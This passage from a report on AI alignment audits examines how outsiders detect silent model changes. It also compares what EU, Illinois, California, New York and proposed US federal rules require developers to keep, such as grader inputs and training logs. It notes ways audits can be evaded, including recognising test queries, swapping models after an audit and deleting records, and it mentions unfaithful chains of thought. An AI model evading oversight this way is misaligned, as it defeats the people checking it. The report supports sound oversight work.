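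These comparisons are harder for closed models, because the auditor may not have a copy of the weights. Chauvin and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. They send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. On models with up to 8 billion weights, this method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though changes made with LoRA were harder to detect. An auditor could record a baseline on the day of the audit and repeat the query every hour for about $0.14 a year.

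Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 services this way and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, so the auditor needs the developer's deployment log to interpret a suspected change. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable services on the OpenRouter marketplace provided.

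Auditors should query the developer's own service, because a reseller may be the cause of any difference in the answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that some unofficial resellers' answers differed statistically from those of the official models they claimed to provide.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a regulator test continuously while posing as an ordinary customer. Otherwise, a company could present a well-behaved model during the audit and replace it afterwards. The disguise helps only while the company can't recognise the test queries. Outsiders also can't query models that a company uses only internally, as Anthropic initially did with Claude Mythos Preview, so for those models an auditor needs someone on site to hash the weights and read the deployment log.

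## What must developers keep and show under current laws and commitments?

An auditor needs a developer's permission or a legal right to hash the weights on the developer's servers or read its deployment log. Laws in the European Union and the United States now give some outsiders such rights. But none of the laws, bills and pledges described here expressly requires a developer to keep grader inputs, reward weights or a log of changes made during training, and they mostly call for descriptions. The EU asks for the most detail about how a developer trained its model, and Illinois has gone furthest among US states by requiring an independent audit.

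### The European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the language models behind most chatbots, to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. They must give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI requires providers to describe their training methods, their main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". They must also explain where the training data came from, how they selected and filtered it, and how much data and computing they used.

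The annex mentions alignment only in a part that applies to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must describe in detail, where applicable, their adversarial testing and "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning".

A developer could meet this duty by accurately describing what each grader was meant to score, without keeping any scores or grader inputs. It could also describe the graders in good faith and still be wrong, as Anthropic would have been if it had based its description of Mythos Preview's graders on what its staff intended.

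Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, document adversarial tests, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties produce records of tests and incidents but few records of training.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it that summer, but Meta refused. The code's Model Documentation Form turns Annex XI into a questionnaire. Signatories describe the main stages of training in a few hundred words, and the form's sample answer includes training on human preferences. They also name any released models that their own model builds on. They must keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release and protect the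 documentation from unintended changes.

The code's safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, is more relevant to the claims in an alignment audit. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model that includes the principles they intend it to follow, how it should rank them, and its system prompt. An auditor checking whether a developer trained a model on its principles would at least have an official copy of them. The chapter's list of possible safety measures includes removing training data that could make a model's chain of thought unfaithful, but developers can choose other measures. The code also does not require them to prove what their graders read.

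Article 91 lets the Commission request information beyond the standard documents if it needs it to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. An official could probably use this power to demand grader inputs if the provider's safety case relied on them, but the provider can hand over only what it has kept. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

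The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Officials and their experts must keep trade secrets confidential. The public sees only a summary of the training content, which describes the data for pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment in broad categories.

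Article 12 of the Act, titled "Record-keeping", requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically while they operate. It does not cover training records, so a log might show which applicants a system rejected in March, but not how anyone trained the underlying model. Providers generally have to keep these logs for at least six months.

### California and New York

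California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

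The law doesn't require developers to keep training records or describe their alignment training. Its main retention rule is that a developer that redacts a published document must keep the original information for five years.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. The report presents this as a way to gather evidence for later laws without fixing rules too early, and concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. For claims about training, the government's checks are weaker than the companies' disclosures, because SB 53 gives outside auditors no right to see the training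 records.

California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. These measures address who may audit and by what standards, but they don't create the records an auditor would need.

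New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish a risk framework and report serious incidents, and it has no audit requirement. An earlier version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Amendments in 2026 replaced most of that text with wording modelled on California's. Even the earlier version did not cover records of the model's training.

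### Illinois and its annual audit

Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the main change as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

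The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

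The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements on risk management and disclosure, including the requirement to follow its own published framework. The developer therefore has a lot of influence over which records are relevant. For example, the auditor has a strong argument for seeing the grader inputs if the framework promises that no grader will score the chain of thought, but a much weaker one if the framework doesn't mention graders. The Act's definition of a frontier model counts the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ threshold, but the Act doesn't require developers to document either process.

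The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the audit covers this prohibition. If a developer argues publicly that its model is safe because staff can read its reasoning and training never put pressure on that reasoning, an auditor could reasonably ask for evidence. A false statement would still be lawful if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's first answer to METR about Opus 4 was apparently sincere, so a case like that would probably depend on whether the company should have checked its training records before answering.

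The Act does not prohibit the developer from deleting the grader inputs before the audit, and without them the auditor could not check the statement. The developer must keep the audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, but the Act sets no such period for the raw records behind it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary of the findings. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

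SB 315 also protects whistleblowers, but only if they are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who launched a secret fine-tuning job might not qualify, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

A U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Its lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Unlike the Illinois law, it would expressly extend the auditor's access beyond materials and records to personnel and systems. This would meet part of Maurice Chiodo's objection that documents are of little use to auditors who can't talk to the staff.

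The bill would also require the largest developers, those that over three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI, to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation. The organisation would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate as well as whether it had followed its own framework, so a developer could no longer avoid questions about graders by leaving graders out of the framework.

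Several of the bill's rules for these organisations would be useful in an alignment audit:

- They would report at least every six months and describe any material limit on their access.
- They and the developer would keep each report and the materials supporting it for at least five years.
- Federal officials could see the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request.
- If an official considered a redaction in the public version too broad, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review it.
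- If new information invalidated an earlier finding that the developer's safeguards were acceptable, they would have seven days to report it.

The five-year rule comes closest to a duty to keep training records. If the organisation relied on a set of grader inputs, those inputs would count as supporting materials. But the rule would not cover inputs that the developer deleted before anyone asked for them, and the bill does not require the developer to record grader inputs at all.

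Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The dates in the Illinois law support this. An auditor who starts work in 2028 may be examining a model trained in 2027, or one that learned from data generated by a model trained in 2026. By then, the grader inputs may be gone.

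The bill's prospects are poor for now. By early September it had only been referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). OpenAI supports parts of it, including independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But at the end of September, President Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse. If the bill passes, it may displace some state rules, because its sponsors want a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

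### What developers have promised

The White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies in place of legislation. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September 2026. They agreed to adopt internal controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, accept outside evaluation, and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

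The companies set dates for these promises on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) also describes the accord as nonbinding.

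The listed commitments don't specify which records the auditors may inspect, how long the companies must keep them or when the auditors must finish. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because a company could hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to judge it by. An auditor negotiating a contract in December would do well to ask for written guarantees that it will have access to training logs and grader inputs, and that the company will immediately stop deleting them.

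### The dispute over access

Developers have understandable reasons to limit what auditors see. Two people familiar with the talks between AI companies and evaluators told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators working inside the companies could take proprietary information to rivals (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 13 October 2026). Grader prompts, reward weights and data mixtures are what an alignment auditor most needs to read, but they would also help a competitor.

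Keeping and sharing these records also creates security and privacy problems. Some transcripts from safety training contain dangerous technical information, and each copy that leaves the developer's premises is another that could be stolen. Preference records may identify the people who rated answers, and conversations with users may contain medical or financial details. EU data-protection law also prevents companies from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. Replacing names with pseudonyms and keeping the records on site can solve most of these problems, but this has to be done before the audit begins.

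The same two people told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters notes that the discussions changed quickly, so the companies' October position may not be their final one. OpenAI can still request redactions under its later arrangement with Transluce.

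A third person, who knew of earlier dealings with the companies, told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. Redwood Research faced this problem when it had to review OpenAI's analysis without knowing the scale of the reinforcement learning. Lilian Edwards told Krywko that decisions about redactions would be "political and commercial", not technical. Chiodo thinks a developer has already given up too much if its first proposal reserves the right to redact.

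Chiodo's position seems too strict for training records. An auditor can report that a grader read the chain of thought in 2% of episodes without publishing the grader's prompt or the number of episodes. The more serious danger is that a developer redacts the finding itself or hides that the auditor never saw half the runs. A contract could let the developer remove technical details while guaranteeing that the auditor can publish the verdict and every limit on access. The FRONTIER Act's rules on licensed organisations provide some of this protection.

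Reuters describes two compromises under discussion, both with drawbacks. Under the first, company employees would observe the embedded evaluators as they work. This might prevent leaks, but an engineer is less likely to admit a mistake while a colleague takes notes. The second would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Evaluators would then depend more heavily on a single company, and the industry would need more of them.

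There are few auditors to choose from. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands. The field is also small, as the later careers of people who worked on the Carnegie report show. One member of the report's writing group now works at Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives developers' incident reports, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a young field, but they make it harder to find auditors with no ties to the companies.

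Evaluators' independence is also disputed for other reasons. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the field's independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Government testers face similar questions about their independence. Officials at the US government's AI testing center, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026).

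The Illinois rules on financial interests would remove some obvious conflicts, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. Having a regulator assign auditors would address this more directly. None of the American measures described here does that, although the FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence.

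On-site inspection is the most practical compromise on access. It keeps sensitive files in the building and lets the auditor read the originals instead of extracts the developer selected. Its main weakness is that an auditor who can't take copies may be unable to prove later what the files contained. The auditor should therefore leave with a list of the files' hashes, and the developer should agree to preserve the files for a fixed period so that a second auditor can check them. Cryptographic proofs that hide data and weights might eventually reduce the need for inspections, but they are still too slow to cover a whole training run.

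The table compares the records that an alignment audit needs with the closest duty in the laws, the EU code and the FRONTIER bill.

| Record or right needed | Closest duty | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dated statement of the model's principles | EU code: signatories give it to the AI Office for models with systemic risk | Links from the statement to training batches |
| Training data and filters | AI Act, Annex XI: sources, amounts, selection and filtering | Hashes of the files used; evidence that the filters ran |
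| Parent models | EU code: names of released models that the new one builds on | Unreleased parents; the parents' own training records |
| Graders and rewards | AI Act, Annex XI: what the model optimises for, and a description of alignment for models with systemic risk | Exact grader inputs, scores and reward weights |
| Changes during training | AI Act, Annex XI: main design choices and reasons | A dated entry for each change |
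| Failed and abandoned runs | None | A register of every run |
| Safety tests | AI Act, Annex XI: methods and results; state laws: summaries of risk assessments | The checkpoint tested and the number of attempts |
| Approvals | Illinois, from 2028: the auditor assesses internal controls | A signed approval that names the checkpoint |
| Access for an outside auditor | Illinois, from 2028: materials reasonably necessary for the audit | An express right to question staff and keep hashes |
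| Long-term storage | EU code: ten years for documentation; FRONTIER bill: five years for materials supporting an assessment | A duty to keep raw training records before an audit begins |
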